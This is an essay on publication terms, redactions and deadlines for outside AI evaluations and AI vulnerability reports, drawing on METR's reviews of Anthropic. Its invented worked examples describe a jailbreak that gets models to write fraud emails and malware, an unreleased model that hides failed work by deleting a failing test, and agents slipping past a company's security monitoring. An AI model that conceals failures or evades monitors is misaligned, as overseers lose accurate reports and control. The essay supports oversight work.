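> 3. The evaluator will publish on 26 May, or on the day the developer releases the model if that comes sooner. It needs no further approval, and the date stays the same if the developer does not reply.
> 4. The developer may redact only information in the categories listed below. It may not redact the evaluator's conclusions or hide the fact that it has made a redaction. The evaluator may say whether it considers a redaction justified.
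> 5. If the sides disagree about a redaction, an independent reviewer named in this agreement will decide within five working days. The disputed passage stays out until then, and the evaluator publishes the rest on time.
> 6. Each redaction ends on the date given below, and the evaluator may then publish the passage. Both sides will keep an unredacted copy until that date.
> 7. Either side may end the work early. The evaluator will announce within five working days who ended it and when, and may publish what it has already found on these terms.
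> 8. The developer will not quote or summarise the evaluation in public before the evaluator publishes it.

| Category | When the redaction ends |
|---|---|
| Customer data and privileged legal advice | Never |
| Architecture, computing power and training methods | 12 months after publication |
| The name of an unreleased model | When the developer announces the model |
| Details of a security bug in the developer's products | 10 June 2027, 45 days after the draft |
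| The method of a jailbreak | 25 July 2027, 90 days after the draft |
| Details that would help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack | No fixed date, but the independent reviewer reconsiders every 12 months |

Publication on 26 May would come 44 days after the end of testing, compared with 64 in the pilot. The developer would have the draft for 30 days, including two working weeks to comment on it. If the evaluator concludes that one of the developer's public safety claims is wrong, the evaluator can publish that part as soon as those two weeks end.

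The first term stops a slow developer from postponing the whole process. Evaluators often need documents or answers that only the developer can provide. If the countdown to publication began only when the evaluator had everything it wanted, a developer could delay publication by leaving one question unanswered. Under this term, the evaluator lists the unanswered question in the report instead.

An early release shortens the review period, but the developer chooses the release date and can wait until it has finished checking. Customers who are about to start using a model need the evaluator's conclusions on the day of release.

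The ban on redacting conclusions is probably the most important part of the fourth term. Without it, a developer could leave every fact in place and remove the conclusion that the risk is high. Some cases will be hard because a conclusion can reveal a secret. If an evaluator concludes that a new training method makes a model deceptive, the developer may want to hide that the method exists. The evaluator can write that "a change in training" had this effect and save the method itself for the following year. Evaluators can withhold a model's name just as easily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one of its models only as "Model 2".

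Withholding commercial secrets for twelve months is a compromise. If the abilities of the best models double every 120 days, they grow about eightfold in a year, so a rival would gain little from learning how a developer trained a year-old model. Scientists studying how risks developed could still use the information. A developer that expects a particular secret to stay valuable for longer could ask the reviewer for one six-month extension, which the reviewer would announce.

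Confidentiality for weapons and cyberattack details is reviewed periodically instead of expiring on a set date, because these details can stay dangerous for much longer. The reviewer might release some material once it has appeared elsewhere and keep the rest private indefinitely.

The seventh term replaces the pilot's silent exit with a public notice, which doesn't have to accuse anyone. Readers need only see "Company A ended the evaluation on 3 April" to know that the published results may not be a fair sample, and the company can add its own explanation. Announcing the evaluation and its planned publication date at the start would be better still, because an unexplained absence of results would then be obvious. If the model's existence is confidential, the announcement can name only the company.

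The last term addresses the risk that a developer with a favourable draft will mention it at a product launch, weeks before anyone can read the evaluator's reservations. If the evaluation then ends early, the public might only ever see the favourable summary.

### Why developers may refuse

A developer's lawyers would first object to giving up control of information before anyone knows what the evaluator will find. Someone with employee-like access may come across a training method that none of the listed redaction categories covers, or several harmless facts that together reveal a valuable secret. This worry is reasonable and explains why companies prefer a phrase like "any non-public information", but such broad wording removes most of the limit on redaction. The agreement could instead let the independent reviewer approve a redaction outside the listed categories if publication would cause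 serious and specific harm. The developer would have to persuade the reviewer, and the evaluator would disclose that the exception was used.

Developers also fear helping their rivals. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. On this view, secrecy helps safety as well as profit, because everyone has less time to prepare if competitors move faster.

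Redacting all technical information would hold back rivals' safety work as well as their capabilities. Cotra points out that AI companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. Researchers at these companies tell her that they read rivals' risk reports for practical help with problems such as monitoring, but she finds that the reports rarely go into enough detail. The categories can partly separate safety information from capabilities information. How a company trains a model to be more capable can stay secret for a year, but a description of how it checks its agents' behaviour usually shouldn't, unless it would teach a model or an attacker to avoid the checks. Some methods serve both purposes, and the reviewer would have to decide how to treat them.

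A third objection is that the evaluator may be wrong. A mistaken report could damage a company before the company can answer, especially if readers can't check the evidence for a year. A period of ten working days for corrections deals with plain errors. If the disagreement is about judgement, the developer can publish a reply on the same day, as CERT/CC has allowed vendors to do since 2000.

The most serious risk is that developers agree to these terms and then show evaluators less. Hypothetically, an evaluator with deep access and weak publication rights might find eight serious problems and be allowed to publish four. With narrow access and strong rights, it might find three and publish all three. Under the first arrangement, the public learns about one more problem and the developer learns about five more that it can fix. An evaluator that insists on perfect terms could therefore leave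 both the public and the developer worse off.

The comparison leaves out what readers can infer from the evaluator's silence. In the second arrangement, they know they are seeing everything the evaluator found. In the first, they can't tell whether the four published problems are the worst or the ones the developer minded least. A right to say that findings were redacted narrows this difference and does the developer little harm, since it reveals no secrets.

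Developers can also restrict access in ways that still allow useful research. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use the company's models. Anthropic collected the data, and the researchers analysed the combined results without reading individual conversations. An evaluator could examine internal monitoring records in a similar way, which would reduce the risk of leaks. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer to collect the data honestly, so this approach works better for studying users than for testing the developer's own safety claims.

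An evaluator that can't get the whole clause should give up the expiry dates first. If the developer has no veto and all redactions and withdrawals are disclosed, readers at least know that something is missing and can ask for it later. An evaluator that accepts a veto is working as a private adviser. Its work can still make a model safer, but the developer shouldn't present it to the public as independent scrutiny.

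Evaluators would have a stronger bargaining position if they all asked for the same publication terms. 春夏冬 notes that the industry has no common standard for what evaluators see or how they report it. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's publication clause can therefore look for another evaluator with a weaker one. If evaluators shared a set of minimum terms, the developer would have to accept them or go without outside evaluation, an uncomfortable choice for a company that has signed the White House accord.

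Funding affects this too. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, while Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government that pays for an evaluation could make a fixed publication date a condition of the grant, and one that licenses or buys frontier models could require developers to accept such a date.

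## Choose what to publish when the date arrives

A finder can meet a publication date by publishing anything from a single sentence to everything others need to repeat the work. METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, a week after its team finished working inside the company. Few software disclosure deadlines are that short. But most of the evidence behind the assessment is still secret, and Anthropic has given no date for releasing it.

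### Five levels of detail

Suppose a finder discovers that a model sometimes tells users it has tested a program when it hasn't. The finder can publish this at five levels of detail.

| What the finder publishes | Example | What readers can check | What an attacker or competitor might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a finding exists | "We reported a problem with this model on 1 December" | Whether the finder publishes on time | A hint about where to look |
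| The conclusion | The model sometimes claims to have run tests it never ran | Whether this contradicts the developer's own statements | Usually little |
| The evidence | 12 false claims in 200 trials, with the model's answers | Whether the conclusion follows from the results | Sometimes figures about how the developer trains its models |
| The method | How the finder chose the tasks and judged the answers | Whether the test measures what the finder thinks it does | An attack technique, or a test to train for |
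| Everything needed to repeat the work | Prompts, code, settings and data | Whether they get the same result | A working attack, if the finding is a jailbreak |

A reader can work out from the 12 false claims in 200 trials that the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. If the method shows that all 200 tasks involved long programs, the rate may not apply to short ones. Anyone with the prompts and code can rerun the test on the next version of the model.

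In this example there is little reason to stop before the last level, because the details don't help anyone attack. Publishing a jailbreak becomes dangerous at the level of the method, while publishing a finding about how a company develops its models causes commercial problems earlier, at the level of the evidence.

Nobody outside the developer can repeat a test on an unreleased model, even with the prompts. To check a finding about such a model, outsiders depend mostly on the evidence and the description of the method.

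### METR's verdict and the missing evidence

METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people. As Bot Mutiny describes, they conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

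The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

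This is a very wide range for anyone making plans. A year would bring about 13 months' worth of progress at 1.1 times the old pace, and nearly three years' worth at 2.9 times. METR settled on about two times, partly because of evidence it couldn't share.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would want this evidence to judge whether the acceleration is real and will last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so a scientist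 who doubts that conclusion can't check it. Mowshowitz also takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, but readers can't compare the two.

The table is still useful because readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, ask for them, and give the conclusions less weight where the gaps matter.

METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Brinsa adds that METR's team was not unanimous. Letting others read the evidence is most valuable when informed people disagree about what it means. Readers would have lost less by seeing only the verdict if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion.

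On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later and declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the redactions a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic's broad agreement with METR's conclusions is some corroboration, since the company has seen all the evidence, but it doesn't help outsiders check either organization's claims.

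A disclosure deadline for the report would not have helped the committee. METR could have complied with its contract and published on the agreed day, and the committee would still have received the same refusal. Only an expiry date on each redaction would eventually have let the committee see the evidence.

### The private and public versions of a risk report

METR's companion review, also published on 5 November, shows what an evaluator can do when allowed to reveal even a little evidence. In its public risk report of 14 August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

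METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording described the result as less than two, which was true, but a reader might reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought roughly two would have been more informative. Only someone who had seen the private estimate could point out the problem.

The size of the acceleration also affects how people judge the company's safety commitments. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

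Readers had only Anthropic's public wording for 83 days. METR then published its comparison, a ratio and a few phrases that would hardly help a rival train a better model. An evaluator can sometimes correct a misleading claim by publishing a small, carefully chosen part of the evidence.

An evaluator can also agree with a conclusion but find serious fault with the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought the evidence in the company's report was inadequate. The case relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's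 release, including its own test results.

If METR had published only that it agreed with the company, readers would not have learned that the company had reached a reasonable answer by a weak method, which might give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

### Cotra's argument for publishing evidence

Cotra made the general argument in September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment came out. Under many proposals, outside evaluators would verify AI companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk and gathering evidence on them.

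Outsiders reading such a report would still have to trust the evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra argues in part that scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain than company employees from moving faster. She expects that if these scientists could study the evidence, the industry would arrive at safety standards that strike a very different balance between speed and safety. Scientists who see only a verdict can't take part in discussing those standards, because they can't tell which of the evaluator's assumptions to dispute.

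Cotra doesn't ask evaluators to publish everything needed to repeat their work. Her example of a good report is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR described its method in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

The November assessment fell well short of this standard. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). METR had little control over this because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR also warned that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, so readers can't assume that an evaluator will object as strongly as it would like to.

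Cotra's standard is most convincing for questions such as how fast AI research is accelerating, where experts can read the same data differently. It matters less for a simple security bug, such as one that lets a chatbot customer read another customer's messages, because there is little to interpret once a finder has demonstrated it.

### Reasons to withhold evidence

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa.

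This is plausible for at least some of the evidence. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, explain that developers keep architecture and training methods private because improving them gives better performance from the same computing power. A rival that read an account of Anthropic's bottlenecks might also learn which experiments to skip.

The argument is weaker for a measure that shows only relative change. Suppose METR set one of Anthropic's efficiency measures to 100 for October 2025 and reported that it had reached 180 a year later. Readers would see the improvement without learning the actual figure or how the company achieved it. Rivals would learn that a large gain was possible, but they would already know that from METR's headline conclusion.

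The argument also isn't a reason to stop a parliamentary committee from reading the evidence in private. The committee doesn't build AI models, so rivals would gain nothing unless somebody leaked the material. Leaks are a real risk, but Anthropic already accepted that risk when it gave METR access. A few technical advisers could read the full report at Anthropic's office and tell the committee whether they agreed with METR.

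Mowshowitz suggests that Congress go further and subpoena Anthropic, a proposal he takes from the writer Kelsey Piper. A subpoena would get the evidence to people with the power to act on it, but legislators are not the independent scientists Cotra has in mind, and they would need advisers too.

Evaluators have their own reasons for keeping some things private. Bucknall and colleagues point out that if a developer trains a model on an evaluator's test questions, the model may do well on them without having the ability they are meant to measure. Publishing exactly how an evaluator scores a model can also encourage developers to tailor their models to the scoring method. Test questions about cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous.

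These concerns justify withholding most of the questions while the evaluator is using them, but do not justify withholding the results or a general description of the method. The evaluator can publish a few sample questions with the report and the rest when it retires the test, provided they are safe to release.

A finder that has to withhold evidence on the publication date can release a cryptographic hash of the unredacted file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. When the evidence comes out, readers can compute the hash again and compare the two to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The hash doesn't help readers judge the evidence in the meantime, but it stops the finder or the developer from improving the evidence unnoticed before its release.

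### Three findings about cryptography

Developers also have to decide how much detail to publish when their own models find something dangerous. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic announced three such findings in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. It published the details of two findings and withheld those of the third.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that should take about 2^128 steps to break would take only about 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered no users. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*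 (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on two encryption algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. This finding was harder to classify because organisations already plan to rely on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that the weaknesses were not serious enough to justify abandoning the algorithms, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had announced no plan to move away from one of them, ML-KEM. Independent cryptographers, who could assess the attack only because Anthropic had published the work, also said it was impractical.

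The third announcement came on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that currently protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and "exact discovery timelines". They said the weaknesses are mathematical, don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

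The companies had good reason to be more careful this time, because a weakness in the underlying mathematics can't be patched. The only complete repair is to stop using the algorithm, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have more engineers and more warning than most organisations. They had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027.

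The public could also act without knowing the details, because the advice is to adopt the new standards whichever old algorithm is weak. But a bank with a thousand systems to replace can't tell which to replace first or how worried to be. CyberScoop notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely.

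A warning with so little detail can go badly, as happened in the week before the joint statement. On 2 December the NSA called on organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, US agencies said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and some people online came to fear that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

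More detail would have calmed some of these fears, but if the companies had listed the widely used algorithms that were safe, attackers could have worked out which ones were not. The joint statement told people how urgent the problem was and what they should do. Even without more detail, a better first warning would also have included a date for further disclosure.

### What should end the secrecy

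When to publish withheld information should depend on why it was withheld. A fixed date works well for commercial secrets. Under the twelve-month limit proposed earlier, METR could publish the redacted evidence on 5 November 2027, or sooner if others had made the same information public.

By the publication date, a finding would probably be worth much less to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned nothing from Anthropic would need only about 35% as much computing power to reach the same performance after a year. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, it would need about 13%. Forecasts could stay valuable for longer, because they concern models that the company hasn't built yet.

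The evidence would also be less useful to a government by then. If METR's estimate is right, twelve months of secrecy now cover about two years of progress at the earlier pace. An expiry date lets scientists check METR's work eventually, but it doesn't help a committee that has to make decisions this winter. The rule should let a small group of independent readers see the full evidence when the report comes out and publish whether they agree with its conclusions. The public would still have to trust those readers, but would no longer have to rely only on the evaluator and the company it examined.

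The cryptographic weaknesses need a different arrangement because publishing the method too soon could harm many people. Waiting for everyone to switch to the new standards would mean never publishing, since some old equipment will never be updated. The date also should not depend on when Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems, because that would protect the two companies and leave slower organisations exposed.

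Secrecy can't last indefinitely either. Two companies separately found such weaknesses within months of each other, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones. They also acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. If a hostile government finds the same method, withholding it no longer keeps it from the most dangerous attacker.

The companies could instead release the information in two stages. They could name the affected algorithms on 30 June 2027, so that organisations with old systems know which to replace first. That would be 207 days after the joint statement, close to the 216 days that Project Zero kept Spectre and Meltdown confidential. Even naming the algorithms would show attackers where to search, so independent cryptographers who had seen the findings should be able to postpone this stage once, to a new public date. They might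 well need to if the weakness breaks an algorithm completely.

The method should be published once the main standards bodies have withdrawn the affected algorithms and the largest internet services have stopped accepting them. Until then, the cryptographers would have to renew the secrecy every twelve months and publish their reasons for doing so. If they didn't renew it, the companies would publish the method.

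Even this condition wouldn't protect old messages that someone has recorded. If the weakness affects encryption, that person could use the published method to read them, however much the internet has changed since. The cryptographers would have to weigh that harm against the value of letting others check the work.

Governments should advise on these decisions but shouldn't make them alone. The NSA protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it could have a reason to keep a useful weakness secret after most of the public no longer needed the secrecy for protection. Including cryptographers from several countries in the decisions would make that harder, though each additional person who knows the method makes a leak more likely.

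## Three findings taken through the procedure, and how to check that the rule is kept

The three findings, the companies and the figures below are invented. In each case the finder sends a complete report on Monday, 1 March 2027. The confidential period is 60 days for a jailbreak, 30 for an unreleased model that hides its failures and 14 for a false safety statement.

### A jailbreak that works on three companies' models

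A researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets the released models of companies A, B and C to write fraudulent emails and simple malware. She sets the publication date at 30 April, sooner than the 90 days proposed earlier for jailbreaks, because her method combines two published techniques and someone else could easily think of it.

She also writes to each of the three companies directly, because she can't rely on a single form to reach them all. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that FLARE-AI is still a demonstration and delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

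| Date | What the companies do | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | All three receive the report and the publication date | Saves her messages and the models' answers |
| 8 March | A and B have replied, C has not | Tries another contact at C and posts a short public notice for each company |
| 15 March | C is still silent | Asks CERT/CC to take over contact with C |
| 24 March | A announces a fix and asks her to publish | Retests A's model and keeps the date |
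| 20 April | B asks to wait until 21 May | Refuses |
| 30 April | C has never answered | Publishes |

Before A's fix, 124 of her 200 attempts on its model succeeded (62%). After it, 6 of 200 newly worded attempts succeeded (3%). A wants customers to know now, but every affected company must consent to early publication, and C isn't answering.

B has a working filter, but it also blocks ordinary questions about email and code. Even a 14-day grace period like the one Google introduced in 2015 would have ended on 14 May, too early for B. B had until 16 April to ask a coordinator for a long extension, but this method isn't dangerous enough to qualify. B can leave the strict filter on until it has a better one, which will annoy its customers but protect other people.

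C's silence is not unusual. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites an academic case in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report. According to CMU, which houses CERT/CC, a FLARE-AI report can enter CERT/CC's system, where specialists review it and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They may decide against it, so the researcher has to keep her own deadline. CERT/CC's standard 45 days, counted from 15 March, would end on 29 April, so she should agree with CERT/CC on a 30 April deadline before handing over the case.

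On 30 April she publishes the method, her test prompts, the success rates for each model and the dates of every reply. She withholds the malware that the models wrote, since nobody needs it to check her work. She has set no release date for it, but will reconsider on 30 April 2028.

Software practice helped her with almost everything about timing, including what to do about B and C. It gave her no way to decide whether 3% counts as fixed, so she published the number. It also gave her little guidance on the harm that publication might do while C's model is still vulnerable. People who receive fraudulent emails can't protect themselves by switching off C's model, although businesses that build on it can move to another. For a method this close to published ones, giving those businesses the chance to move is probably enough to justify publishing. If the method had given attackers a new way to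 cause large-scale harm, a coordinator could have postponed publication to 29 July at the latest.

### An unreleased model that conceals failed work

An evaluator tests an unreleased model at company D under the model clause set out earlier. In 60 of 500 tasks (12%), the model fails at part of the work and hides the failure, for example by deleting a test that its program failed. The true rate on tasks like these is probably between 9% and 15%.

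D receives the draft on 1 March and has until 15 March to point out errors and mark redactions. The evaluator publishes on 31 March, or on the day D releases the model if that comes sooner.

D asks to remove the model's name, the computing power used to train it, and a passage about the cause. According to that passage, concealment rose from 4% to 12% after D began rewarding the model for finishing tasks quickly. The evaluator accepts the first two redactions and disputes the third. D reasonably worries that rivals will copy the reward to make their own models faster. But other developers could use the passage to avoid creating a model that hides its failures.

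The independent reviewer has until 22 March to decide. A sensible compromise would keep both percentages and the words "a change in training", and remove the description of the reward. Readers would learn that training made the problem worse, but other developers would have to wait a year to learn how.

On 25 March, D reports that it has retrained the model and that the rate is now 3%. The evaluator can't repeat 500 tasks in the remaining days, so it publishes 12% as its own result and 3% as D's. Waiting to check the new figure would make a better paper, but D could then delay publication further by retraining again.

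The name stays secret until D announces the model, and the computing power and the reward stay secret until 31 March 2028. That is a long wait for legislators, but a real dispute suggests a way around it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic refused to give a UK parliamentary committee the redacted parts of METR's assessment. The same day, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the committee could still see it in private. An access agreement could settle this in advance by naming the public bodies that may read the full text on publication day.

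The fixed disclosure date comes from software security, but a researcher who reports a phone flaw has no contract with the vendor and can normally explain the cause in full. Software security has no standard way to separate the cause of a flaw from a trade secret.

### A safety statement that contradicts internal figures

Company E claims on its website that its monitoring catches more than 99% of attempts by its AI agents to get around security rules. An evaluator with access to E's records finds an internal test in which the monitoring caught 184 of 200 planted attempts, or 92%. The evaluator sends E the evidence on 1 March and plans to publish on 15 March. It posts no early notice, because naming the document would reveal most of the finding.

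The two weeks allow time to catch mistakes such as faulty tests. On 10 March E replies that six of the 16 missed attempts were faulty tests that broke no rule. The evaluator checks the records, agrees, and changes the result to 184 of 194, or 95%.

E also says it meant the 99% to cover only serious attempts. The website didn't mention this limit, so the evaluator keeps its conclusion and prints E's explanation beside it, much as CERT/CC has published vendors' accounts since 2000. Finally, E asks for another month to improve its monitoring. The evaluator refuses, because better monitoring in April wouldn't help customers who relied on the wrong figure in February.

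E corrects its website on 12 March. The evaluator still publishes three days later, because people who read the old figure may never look at the page again. It publishes the original claim, the corrected test result and the date of E's correction. The types of attempt that escaped the monitoring stay secret until 15 April, when the 45-day limit for a security bug ends.

This works only if the evaluator has the right to publish the 95% figure. Under the terms of METR's November review, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information, E could have removed it. Readers would then have had only the evaluator's word that the public claim was too high.

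Most safety statements are also too vague to test this way, as Cotra argues. METR's objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report included the coarseness of the questions and their framing. A company can't answer such objections by correcting a number, but two weeks is still enough for it to write a reply, and readers can compare the arguments.

Software disclosure offers a precedent for E's right to reply, but not for the length of the reply period. Software deadlines allow time for repairs, while E only needed to check some records and edit a web page.

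### A register that outsiders can check

An auditor needs to know which dates the finders originally promised. Project Zero's early notices, which give the report date and the deadline, are a good starting point. Willis announced that Google Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, would also try these notices. An AI register should add the actual publication date, any extension, when each redaction expires, and whether either side ended the work early.

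The finding about E can't go on a public register on 1 March. The evaluator could instead give the entry to a coordinator that day, with instructions to make it public on 15 March. The entry would then appear even if the evaluator quietly dropped the finding.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of evaluations and marks which ones involved the developer. Outsiders can count the published reports, but the list doesn't give promised dates or mention abandoned work. It also omits METR's September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, perhaps because METR considered that assessment preliminary. A register used for auditing needs a rule for which evaluations to include.

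### Five measures and how to game them

| Measure | How to calculate it | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Share published on time | Findings published by their original date, divided by all findings whose original date has passed | Finders let dates slip |
| Median delay | The middle value of the days from the end of testing to publication, including the days so far for unpublished findings | Publication is slow even if nobody breaks a promise |
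| Share of key evidence redacted | Items the developer removed wholly or partly, divided by those the evaluator listed as important | Readers have to trust the verdict |
| Redactions past their expiry date | Passages still secret after the agreed day | Nobody restores what the developer removed |
| Withdrawals | Evaluations that either side ended before publication | Unwelcome results disappear |

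An evaluator can get a perfect on-time record by promising very distant dates, publishing only one vague sentence on the day, or replacing old dates with new ones. If an evaluator publishes eight of ten findings on their original dates and the other two on extended dates, its on-time rate is 80%, but a register that shows only the latest dates would put it at 100%. The auditor should therefore use the original dates and record how much detail the evaluator published.

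The median delay shows when deadlines are distant, but it can hide unpublished findings. Suppose an evaluator publishes three findings after 20, 30 and 40 days, and two others are still secret after 300. The median is 30 days for the published findings and 40 for all five. Even the higher figure barely reflects the two secret findings, so the auditor should list those separately. An evaluator could also lower the median by reporting dozens of easy jailbreaks, which is a reason to calculate it separately for each kind of finding. The delay should be measured from the evaluator's last day of access to the model, so that no one can relabel the last months of testing as "analysis".

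The share of key evidence redacted is the easiest measure to distort, because somebody has to decide what counts as key. If a developer removes six of eight important items, the share is 75%, but an evaluator can lower it to 25% by adding 16 trivial items to the list. The evaluator should finalize the list before the developer sees the draft, and the auditor should check a sample.

Two of METR's reports show why a simple count of redactions wouldn't be enough. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 evaluation: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. In the November 2026 assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that it was hard to describe some of those redactions without revealing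 what it had agreed to hide, so an auditor may have to accept a rough figure.

A developer can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted no specific redactions in Anthropic's February report that the company had asked it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave it out. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, METR (2026) wrote a first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Any edits made this way may be harmless, but a count of redactions would not include them. An evaluator should disclose any substantive change it made at the developer's request.

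A developer can avoid overdue redactions by never agreeing to an expiry date. None of Anthropic's redactions from the November assessment would count as overdue, because the company has set no date for lifting them, and White's letter to the committee didn't offer one. The auditor should therefore report how many redactions have no end date and how often the developer has renewed the others. Evaluators can also be at fault, since D's evaluator has to publish the missing passages once the redactions expire in March 2028, and it may be busy with another model by then.

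A developer can avoid withdrawing from an evaluation by refusing to start one. Ruberry reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit a model to a British institute, so there was no evaluation to withdraw from. The register should include refused requests, although a refusal means little if the request came from someone unqualified to do the work. A developer might also pause an evaluation indefinitely, so the auditor should count a paused evaluation as a withdrawal if the publication date passes with no report. The register should also state who ended the work, because an evaluator that wants to protect its relationship with a company could describe a withdrawal as a scheduling problem.

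Most evaluators will have too few findings for percentages to mean much. If an evaluator has four findings due in a year, one late report lowers its score from 100% to 75%. It is more useful to read all four entries and ask why one was late.

The auditor can check the register by asking each developer for a list of the reports it received and comparing that list with the finders' entries. If D has a report from 1 March that isn't on the register, the evaluator has to explain why. If the register lists a report that D can't find, the evaluator's saved messages should show whether D received it.
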